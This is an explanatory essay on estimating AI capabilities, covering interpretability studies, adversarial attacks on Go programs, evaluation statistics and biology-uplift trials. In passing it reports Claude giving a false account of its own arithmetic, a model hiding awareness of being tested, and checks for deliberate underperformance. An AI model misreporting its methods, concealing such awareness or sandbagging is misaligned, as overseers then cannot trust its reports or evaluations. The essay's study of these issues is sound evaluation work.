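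In 2022, Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis reported a "hidden vocabulary" in DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that makes pictures from written descriptions. The text in its pictures was often gibberish. When the two researchers entered some of this gibberish as a description, it seemed to have a consistent meaning. "Apoploe vesrreaitais", for example, tended to produce pictures of birds.

Critics replied that the phrases were less consistent than this suggested, especially when combined with other words. They also pointed out that parts of "Apoploe" resemble the Latin names of bird families. DALL-E 2 processed text in fragments of words, so a made-up word that shared fragments with real names could produce birds even if the program had not invented a language.

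Many language models write reasoning text, or a chain of thought, before they answer, and this text can be harder to review. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that three models, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more legible reasoning. Illegible text alone doesn't show that a model is thinking in a way too advanced for us to follow, though it is tempting to read it that way.

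The study made a model answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, to test whether the illegible parts mattered. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts were useful. But when the model tried the same questions repeatedly, its less legible attempts were no more or less likely to be right. Removing passages also leaves a broken text that the model would not normally have written, which could itself lower accuracy. A fairer test would compare this drop with the drop from removing an equal amount of legible text.

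Much of R1's strange text may not have come from the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* ran the same code on the same science questions but used a different company's servers. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No example scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original study. R1 also answered more of the questions correctly on the new servers. Another researcher commented on the post that he had similar difficulty reproducing the result for R1.

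The illegible text may therefore have come partly from how one company ran the model. If so, anyone who read it as alien thought was impressed by a technical fault. This doesn't explain every case, since the original study found illegible reasoning in other models too, and one commenter argued that such text has a structure people could learn.

Evaluators can test whether strange text in a model's reasoning is useful without relying on their own impression of it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a weaker model the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and measures how well it can continue. If the weaker model does better with the strange text than without it, the text contains something usable. If it does no better, the text may be useless, or useful only to the model that wrote it. To find out which, evaluators can return the text to the stronger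 model, once intact and once with the strange passages replaced by random words, and compare how many answers it gets right.

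## Looking inside the model and revising the estimate

Researchers can replace some of the numbers inside a model, just as they can replace passages of its written reasoning, and see whether its answers change. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, relies heavily on such experiments. Finding part of the mechanism behind a behaviour can raise an estimate of the model's capability, lower it or leave it unchanged.

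### How to test an explanation

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested the two-step explanation:

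1. They located the activity in the model that contributed to the answer. They described it in terms of "features", patterns of activity that tend to appear with a recognisable concept. One group appeared with Texas, and another when the model was about to name a capital.
2. They worked out what should happen if the explanation was right. Replacing Texas with California should change the answer to Sacramento.
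3. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, which they had found by giving the model a similar sentence about Oakland.
4. They compared the result with the prediction. The model wrote "Sacramento".

The third step is needed because a feature can accompany a concept without affecting the answer. A car's warning light comes on when the engine overheats, but removing the bulb doesn't cool the engine.

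The researchers also found signs of a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which the model used alongside the two steps. An evaluator who concluded that the model was only reasoning or only remembering would therefore have been wrong.

Lindsey and colleagues traced these steps in a more readable approximation of Claude, then made the changes in Claude itself. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published a selection of the successes. Their examples show that a mechanism exists, but not how often the model uses it.

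### Arithmetic without the school method

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates that the sum is near 92. Another determines that the sum ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Claude had learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

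Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that four other language models do arithmetic by an even less tidy method. They gave a model a problem such as "226 − 68 =", replaced the activity of one component with its activity on an unrelated problem, and measured how far the answer shifted. This identified a circuit, the set of components that does the task. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activity, the model favored the right answer 96% as strongly as before.

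Nikankin and colleagues then looked at individual neurons, the units in a layer that each output one number. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for correct arithmetic, and 91% of these matched simple rules. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range. Other neurons responded to properties such as an even first number. The model reaches 158 through the combined small effects of many neurons, as no single rule produces it. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

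To check that the rules mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems that rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems generally fell less.

These findings should lower an evaluator's estimate of how far the ability extends. The school method works for numbers of any length, while a collection of rules about particular ranges gives no reason to expect success outside them. But Nikankin and colleagues studied numbers up to about 1,000, which their main model reads as single tokens. They note that a model that reads separate digits might work differently.

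Their explanation was also poor at predicting which problems the models would get wrong. They expected wrong answers where too few rules applied, but the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right. The rules' combined push towards the right answer was only slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong. An evaluator could use this study to decide which larger numbers to test, but not to predict which problems with smaller numbers the model would get wrong.

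Claude's addition is more general in another respect. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in an academic citation. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped this feature for the one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should. Someone who tested only bare sums would have missed how widely the model can apply its arithmetic.

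### Mechanisms that support a higher estimate

Modular addition is addition on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do modular addition and worked out the whole method the networks used. Their clock had 113 numbers, according to the summary in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023).

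The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles, using rules from trigonometry such as:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

To add a and b, it scores every possible answer c by how close c is to a + b around the circle:

score of c = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each value of k corresponds to a different circle, which the numbers go round k times as fast. For the right answer, every cosine is 1. With only k = 1, the number next to the right answer would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1, but with k = 40 it scores −0.61. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the networks used between three and eight values of k.

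This method works for all 12,769 pairs of numbers, including those the researchers left out of training, so it supports a broader claim than a good score on a sample would. The method also implies that the network would fail at ordinary addition, giving 17 as the answer to 60 + 70.

Such networks first memorise the training examples and do badly on new ones, then improve suddenly much later, a pattern researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circle method grew gradually before that improvement. Someone who measured its growth could have raised their estimate while the test score was still poor.

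A network doing multiplication on a clock seemed to use a less understandable method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because researchers had analysed the network with a mathematical tool suited to addition. With a tool suited to multiplication, they could see that the network turns multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. On a clock with seven numbers, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3²⁺³, or 3⁵, which is 5. Anyone who took the network's inscrutability as a sign of a deeper method would have been misled by the researchers' choice of tool.

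In chess, researchers have explained a more impressive ability, though less completely. The engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. The search looks ahead by design, while the network alone receives one position and gives each legal move a probability. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports correlational and causal evidence that the network also looks ahead in many tactically complex positions, rather than only recognising familiar patterns.

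*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes a network that has 15 layers and about 109 million weights and keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. Researchers can therefore replace the activity on one square with activity from an altered position and see whether the move the network chooses changes. If the activity on a square that matters only for a later move affects the current move, the network is using information about later moves.

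This result justifies higher expectations of the network in unfamiliar tactical positions, where memory of similar games would be little help. But Jenner and colleagues chose unusually complex positions, and they did not work out the exact procedure or test whether the network compares several lines of play. Look-ahead also doesn't guarantee that the network will choose its move on that basis. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors, roughly the preferences a network has picked up in training, override look-ahead in a chess network.

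Language models can also look ahead, although people often say they only predict the next word. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers then inserted a different planned word, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, so the model may not always plan, or their method may miss some plans.

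### A gap behind a superhuman score

Go programs are famous for strange but strong moves, such as AlphaGo's move 37, but they can also have strange weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by steering KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the trick and consistently beat superhuman programs without help from a computer.

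The result is consistent with KataGo's record of beating strong players who try to win in ordinary ways. But people who heard that the program was "superhuman at Go" would probably have expected it to beat weak players too, and nobody understood it well enough to predict the exception.

Playing more ordinary games would have been a slow way to find this gap. If the fatal kind of position comes up by chance in one game out of 100,000, an evaluator who watched 1,000 games would have a 99% chance of never seeing it. An opponent who knows the trick can create it in nearly every game. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes such opponents as a way to put a lower limit on a program's "exploitability", its worst-case loss compared with perfect play, which a win rate against ordinary opponents does not measure.

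The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, so matches between these programs might not have revealed the flaw. Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness remained even in versions of KataGo with extra training against the attack. If nobody can explain a program's strength, the evaluator can't tell where that strength ends and needs someone to search for its limits.

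### Failures that hide an ability

Internal evidence can also show that a low score underestimates a model's capability. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a set with two possible answers per question. When researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, roughly chance.

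The researchers traced the fall in accuracy to 48.1% to features that respond to harm and to refusal, which together reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Anthropic presented this as an early result, like one a colleague might share at a lab meeting. Still, someone who had seen only the 48.1% score would have concluded that the model didn't know the subject.

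The same problem affects "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge and then check that its test score has fallen. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge, not remove it. Someone might therefore be able to recover it, so an evaluator should try to do so before reporting that the model lacks it.

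### What researchers could read by late 2026

In 2026, several groups argued that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. Many had given up on neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They studied features instead, which they find by training a second model to break the first model's activity into parts.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), published through an Anthropic research programme, examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" in text about password cracking, for the program John the Ripper, and in text about the Gospels, for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems arbitrary if one looks only at what activates it. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two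 unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The interpretability company Goodfire had reached similar conclusions a little earlier. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, then tested whether another model could use a description to predict when the neuron would fire. The model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy, because a vague description like "American states" might do nearly as well as "Colorado" against random text. A harder test simulated a neuron's activity token by token, and the simulated activity repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

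A model can be hard to understand even if each of its neurons is clear. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, someone reading one label a second would need more than three days to get through a single token in the largest model. The published studies also used models whose weights anyone can download. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on designs those laboratories keep secret.

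Anthropic and Google DeepMind have meanwhile lowered their ambitions for explaining models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work. It now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), whose first author, Neel Nanda, had also led the work on modular addition.

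One of Lindsey's reasons is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This matters for estimating capability because evaluators learn less from reading what a model writes when it can do more of its reasoning unwritten.

### Explanations that sound right

An explanation of a model can be convincing and wrong. In 2019, Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, found a circuit in an image-recognition network where a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" among unrelated neurons so that later layers could read it back out. The example helped persuade much of the field that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata says they misinterpreted the circuit, because no later part of the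 network reads that combination.

His new account needs the same scrutiny. He estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, but calls the audits behind this figure preliminary. The figure also depends on what counts as one job. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, explanations based on individual neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on patterns across many neurons.

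Automatic explanations carry a similar risk. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn internal activity into English and another to turn the English back into activity. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. The descriptions were still useful in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where they pointed to cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers rightly checked these findings by other methods, since a fluent description of internal activity can be wrong.

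Some people think we could do without most of this. In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers point out that we can't inspect each other's brains either. We decide whom to trust by asking for reasons, changing the assumptions, looking for inconsistencies and challenging the answers. They propose that we question AI systems in the same way and continue after release. They accept that a model's account of its reasoning may have little to do with what it computed, but add that people also invent reasons for their behaviour without realising it.

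When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude gave a false answer. Follow-up questions about carrying might have produced another false answer that was perfectly consistent with the first. But asking for 36 + 69, or for the same sum in a story about apples, tests what the model can do, even if its account of its methods is wrong. Chater and Myers warn that a system could pass every check of this sort and still be unreliable or deceptive. KataGo's opponents could test it only by playing Go, and in years of games they missed a weakness that a purpose-built attack found.

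### Turning an explanation into a prediction

An explanation should change a capability estimate only where it predicts successes or failures that the evaluator did not already expect. The evaluator should then test the prediction.

Suppose a small model gets 98% of two-digit sums right, and researchers find that it adds by a simplified version of Claude's method. One path estimates the sum to within 3%, and the other gets the last digit right. The model answers with the number nearest to its estimate that has the right last digit, so it is correct whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. If the estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within that 3% range, accuracy should drop quickly on larger sums.

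| True sum | Largest error in the estimate | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | about 3 | 100% |
| 300 | 9 | 56% |
| 1,500 | 45 | 11% |

Before testing the model on sums around 1,500, an evaluator might have guessed that it would get 90% right. The explanation lowers the best guess to 11%. The estimate for two-digit sums stays at 98%, because the evaluator has measured that directly. Marking the model down on two-digit sums because it "only estimates and looks up digits" would be an example of the AI effect.

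The explanation also predicts that the model will sometimes get 152 + 148 wrong by answering 290 or 310. Someone using the school method might forget to carry and get 290, but forgetting to carry never makes an answer too high. Repeated answers like 310 would therefore favour the researchers' explanation over the model's own claim that it carries.

The evaluator writes all this down and then tries 200 new sums around 1,500. If the model gets about 22 right and nearly all its wrong answers end in the correct digit, the evaluator has good reason to use the explanation in the estimate. If the model gets 190 right, the researchers have missed something, perhaps another path that gets the tens digit right, and the evaluator should base the estimate on the test result instead.

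If the prediction holds, a business can also use it to decide how to check the model's work. A bookkeeper who checks only the last digit of each total would miss nearly every mistake, but comparing each total with an independent estimate would catch the large ones.

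## Wording the capability claim

To report what a system can do, an evaluator needs two statements, one about what the system did in testing and one about what nobody yet knows about how it did it. Writers often combine them, as in "It reviews contracts so well that even its creators can't explain it", which makes the creators' ignorance sound like a measure of skill. Written separately, they might be "It found 87% of the faults in a set of leases" and "Its developers don't know what it looks for." Anyone with the leases can check the 87%. The developers' ignorance adds nothing to that score, but it is a reason to be cautious about contracts unlike those leases.

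### Four strengths of claim

Capability claims differ in strength. Each claim in the table needs more evidence than the one above it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It did this once | The output, a check that it is right, the number of attempts, and any help from people |
| It does this reliably | A success rate on a stated kind of task, with the number of tasks, the conditions and a margin of error |
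| It does this on new kinds of task | Success rates on tasks unlike those in its training and earlier tests, chosen before anyone sees the results |
| It has the general ability | An agreed definition of the ability, good results across its whole range, and a determined search for failures |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that the models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. These are claims that the models did something once, so a single case is enough to establish each. But a physicist who wants to know whether the models are likely to solve her problem would also need to know how many problems the testers tried.

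The evaluation group METR expresses a model's reliability as a "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails about half of tasks that long.

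Many readers take the METR graph as evidence of general ability. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people posting it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although its tasks come from software engineering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is more careful. It found acceleration on three measures but noted that these measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, and that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

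Performance on a benchmark can differ greatly from performance at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations, not METR's own measurements, and people disagree about what explains the gap. Still, ratios that large are a strong reason not to read a benchmark horizon as a prediction about office work.

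Claims about general ability also lack a unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement, as one extra degree does for temperature. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that time in hours is not such a scale either. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Even if one system's time horizon is ten times longer than another's, the claim that it is "ten times more capable" has no agreed meaning.

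### Rewriting an overclaimed sentence

Here is an invented press release: "Our AI has mastered contract law at a superhuman level, and even its creators can't explain how." An evaluator with the test results can correct it in six steps.

1. Give the mystery its own sentence. "Our AI has mastered contract law at a superhuman level. Its developers can't explain how."
2. Name the task. The developers tested the system on commercial leases in which lawyers had each planted one fault, so "mastered contract law" becomes "finds planted faults in commercial leases".
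3. Give the count and the margin of error. It found 261 of 300 faults, which is 87%, with a 95% interval of 83% to 90%.
4. Replace "superhuman" with a comparison. Twelve property lawyers, with 30 minutes for each lease, found 78% of the same faults.
5. Add the mistakes that the announcement left out. The system also reported faults in 15% of leases that had none, compared with 5% for the lawyers.
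6. Say how far the result extends. On 100 employment contracts, the system found only 61% of the faults.

The repaired version reads: "Our AI found 87% of planted faults in 300 commercial leases, compared with 78% for twelve property lawyers, but raised three times as many false alarms. It found 61% in employment contracts. Its developers don't know what it relies on, so they can't predict how it will do on other kinds of contract."

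This wording is longer, but it can still be cut to a short headline, such as "AI finds more faults in leases than lawyers do, with more false alarms."

A dismissive sentence needs the same treatment. The claim that the system "only matches patterns from leases it has seen" describes how it works, which the developers have said they don't know. The sentence should be cut unless the critic has evidence that the developers lack.

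### How ignorance widens an estimate

Inscrutability has one legitimate role in a capability estimate, which is to make the estimate less certain. It doesn't make it higher.

Suppose a model completes 25 of 84 dangerous tasks in a test, or 30%. A safety team has decided that a true success rate above 50% would require stronger safeguards. With 84 tasks, chance alone gives the estimate a standard deviation (its typical distance from the truth) of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 84), or 5 percentage points. The threshold is four standard deviations above the estimate, so if the errors follow a bell curve, the probability that the true rate exceeds it is practically zero.

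But the team also wants to know how the model would do with other instructions, other tools and slightly different tasks. If engineers understood the model's method, they might be able to work this out. Since they don't, the team looks at earlier models and finds that such changes moved success rates up or down with a standard deviation of about 14 points. The two sources of error combine like this:

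total standard deviation = √(5² + 14²) ≈ 15 points

| Standard deviation | Best estimate | Chance that the true rate is above 50% | Chance that it is below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 30% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 15 points | 30% | 9% | 9% |

The best estimate is still 30%. The team now has more reason to worry that the model is dangerous, and equally more reason to suspect that it is nearly useless. People who treat mystery as a sign of power notice only the added reason to worry.

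A 9% chance that the model is highly capable may be enough to act on. If leaving out necessary safeguards would do 50 times as much harm as installing unnecessary ones, the team should install them whenever the chance is above 2%. But the model would still not have shown a high capability, so the team would be wrong to announce afterwards that it had turned out to be dangerous.

Greater uncertainty does shift the average at the ends of the scale, because a success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. More uncertainty raises the estimate for a model that scored 0% and lowers it for one that scored 100%.

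With 840 tasks of the same kind, the error from chance would fall from 5 points to 1.6, but the probability of exceeding the threshold would still be about 8%. The team would learn more by varying the instructions, tools and tasks. Extra tasks do help when chance is the main problem. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimates for recent models became significantly more precise, even though no one understood those models any better.

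### Why a failed attempt sets no upper limit

Elicitation means using prompts, tools and extra training to bring out what a model can do. A fair success shows that the model can do at least that well, but a failure shows only that this attempt didn't bring the ability out.

Suppose a model completes 12% of a set of tasks with plain instructions, 31% with better tools and several tries, and 44% after extra training. An evaluator who stopped at plain instructions would report 12%. One who tried all three methods could report "at least 44%", but couldn't call 44% the model's limit, because somebody with more time or a better idea might get 55%.

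She needs other evidence to argue for an upper limit. She could show that further effort has stopped improving the score, or that her team had more skill and money than the people whose misuse she is worried about. She also has to consider whether the model is deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes such a check on OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that this was unlikely, and OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR more confidence that the measured capabilities weren't misleading.

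Poor elicitation is a good reason to think that a better-equipped user could achieve more with the model. That reason would be just as strong if engineers understood every weight in it.

A test that is too easy also gives only a lower limit, because a model that passes everything might also pass a much harder test. Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

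### "We cannot rule it out"

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. These safeguards, called ASL-3, included classifiers that block certain requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and over 100 security controls to stop people from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* stated that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the ASL-3 safeguards.

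Anthropic's policy at the time required the stronger safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not established that the model was far enough below it. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wasn't claiming to know Claude Opus 4 was risky, only that "we can't rule it out". The safeguards were therefore not proof that the model could help a novice build a weapon.

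"We cannot rule it out" can be an empty phrase, since it applies to almost anything. In this case it had some content, because Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the safeguards. Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. An evaluator can make the phrase more informative by adding a rough probability and describing a test result that would have settled the question.

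Anthropic's biology assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 shows why that result matters. The company judged that the model had not crossed its next threshold, which concerns novel weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes figures from an exercise in which teams worked with the model on two scenarios, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model.

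Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold, but asks what higher number would have triggered it. This is a fair criticism, because readers who don't know whether 30 working days would have been enough can't tell how close 15 is. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden leap in advance. Anthropic is reassured partly by the model's poor judgement about which ideas are new and which details matter, but somebody might find a way around that weakness between assessments.

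The participants' statements are also only opinions about what would have happened without the model. To find out, researchers need a group that works without AI.

### A direct test with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran such a comparison between June and August 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only.

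Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Nine successes were too few to measure the difference precisely, so Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

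The trial supports the claim that mid-2025 models did not significantly increase the number of novices who finished, and probably did not make success on such tasks more than about 2.6 times as likely. The best estimate is a modest benefit, with novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed, so "AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory" would understate the result. But the interval includes the possibility of no benefit, so stating the 1.4 figure as an established effect would be an overclaim.

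The type of task matters too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices used a computer to answer biology questions and write code for biology tasks. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Someone who reports that AI "helps novices with biology" should say whether the novices worked on a computer or in a laboratory.

Elicitation also limits what the laboratory trial can show. The models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and suggested unsuitable materials, and participants had difficulty getting accurate answers. An expert might have got better answers, but for a claim about novices, this difficulty is part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

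The trial began about a month after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. Its result reduced the kind of uncertainty behind that decision and made a very large effect look less likely, at least for the models of that time. The result doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake, since Anthropic had to decide without that evidence. It also doesn't show what novices could do with Claude Mythos 5.2.

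### Capabilities that are rising and harder to measure

Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities AI needs for AI research are growing fast but becoming harder to measure. Both can be true because people can know that an ability is growing quickly without knowing its exact level.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. Weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. But the 95% interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to separate the best models. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours on new and harder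 tasks. That is within Cotra's original range, so her first forecast may turn out better than she feared.

Analysts' choices matter more when a model passes most of the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that correcting one mistake in the statistical method lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had a smaller effect on earlier ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though one possible bias remained untested. "Time horizons are doubling every few months" is therefore a safer claim than "this model has a 27-hour horizon".

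Progress is hardest to measure on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Quoting only the lack of useful designs would leave out this improvement, but the improvement alone might give the impression that the models can already do this work.

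### What a report should disclose

STREAM, a reporting standard, turns much of this into a checklist. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with advice from 23 experts, for benchmark tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. Among other things, it asks developers to state:

- which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, and what evidence would show that their conclusions are wrong
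- the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active during the test, and the methods of elicitation
- the number of questions and runs, with a measure of uncertainty
- who the human comparison group were, how the developers recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's
- what they expect from models in the near future, and any notable disagreements about the results

The details about people matter because, as McCaslin and colleagues note, some developers claim scores "above human average" without clearly defining the humans' expertise. The details about safeguards matter because a model that refuses to answer may appear to lack the capability. The rule-in and rule-out results would also let readers answer Mowshowitz's question about Claude Mythos 5.2.

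STREAM covers the quality of reporting but not of the test itself, so a developer could fill in every item for a benchmark whose answers are all in the training data. Some details could help people misuse a model, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving those details to an independent body, which would then add a public statement.

Sometimes the public doesn't know something because a company has chosen not to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says at the start that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help competitors. METR also disclosed that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore distinguish what METR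 concluded, what Anthropic withheld and what neither knows, which they couldn't do from a bare statement that "nobody outside understands how fast AI is improving AI."

### Mystery as a sales pitch and as a warning

Campolo and Crawford (2020), in *Enchanted Determinism*, discuss a way of talking that describes neural networks as magical, in that science can't explain them, but also deterministic, in that they reveal facts about people's identities, emotions and characters. They distinguish this from ordinary hype, which covers up failures, because enchanted determinism occurs when a system succeeds, at least by the narrow standard its engineers chose. One of their examples is an attempt to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces.

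They argue that this language protects the makers of AI systems from accountability. Imagine a company that sells software for rating job applicants from video interviews, and says that the ratings are 80% accurate and that nobody can explain them. A rejected applicant has no reasons to dispute, and the 80% figure makes objecting sound unreasonable. She should ask what the ratings predict. If they only match the opinions of recruiters who watched the same videos, the software may be copying those recruiters' prejudices. In that case, its inscrutability would be a reason to test it further rather than defer to it.

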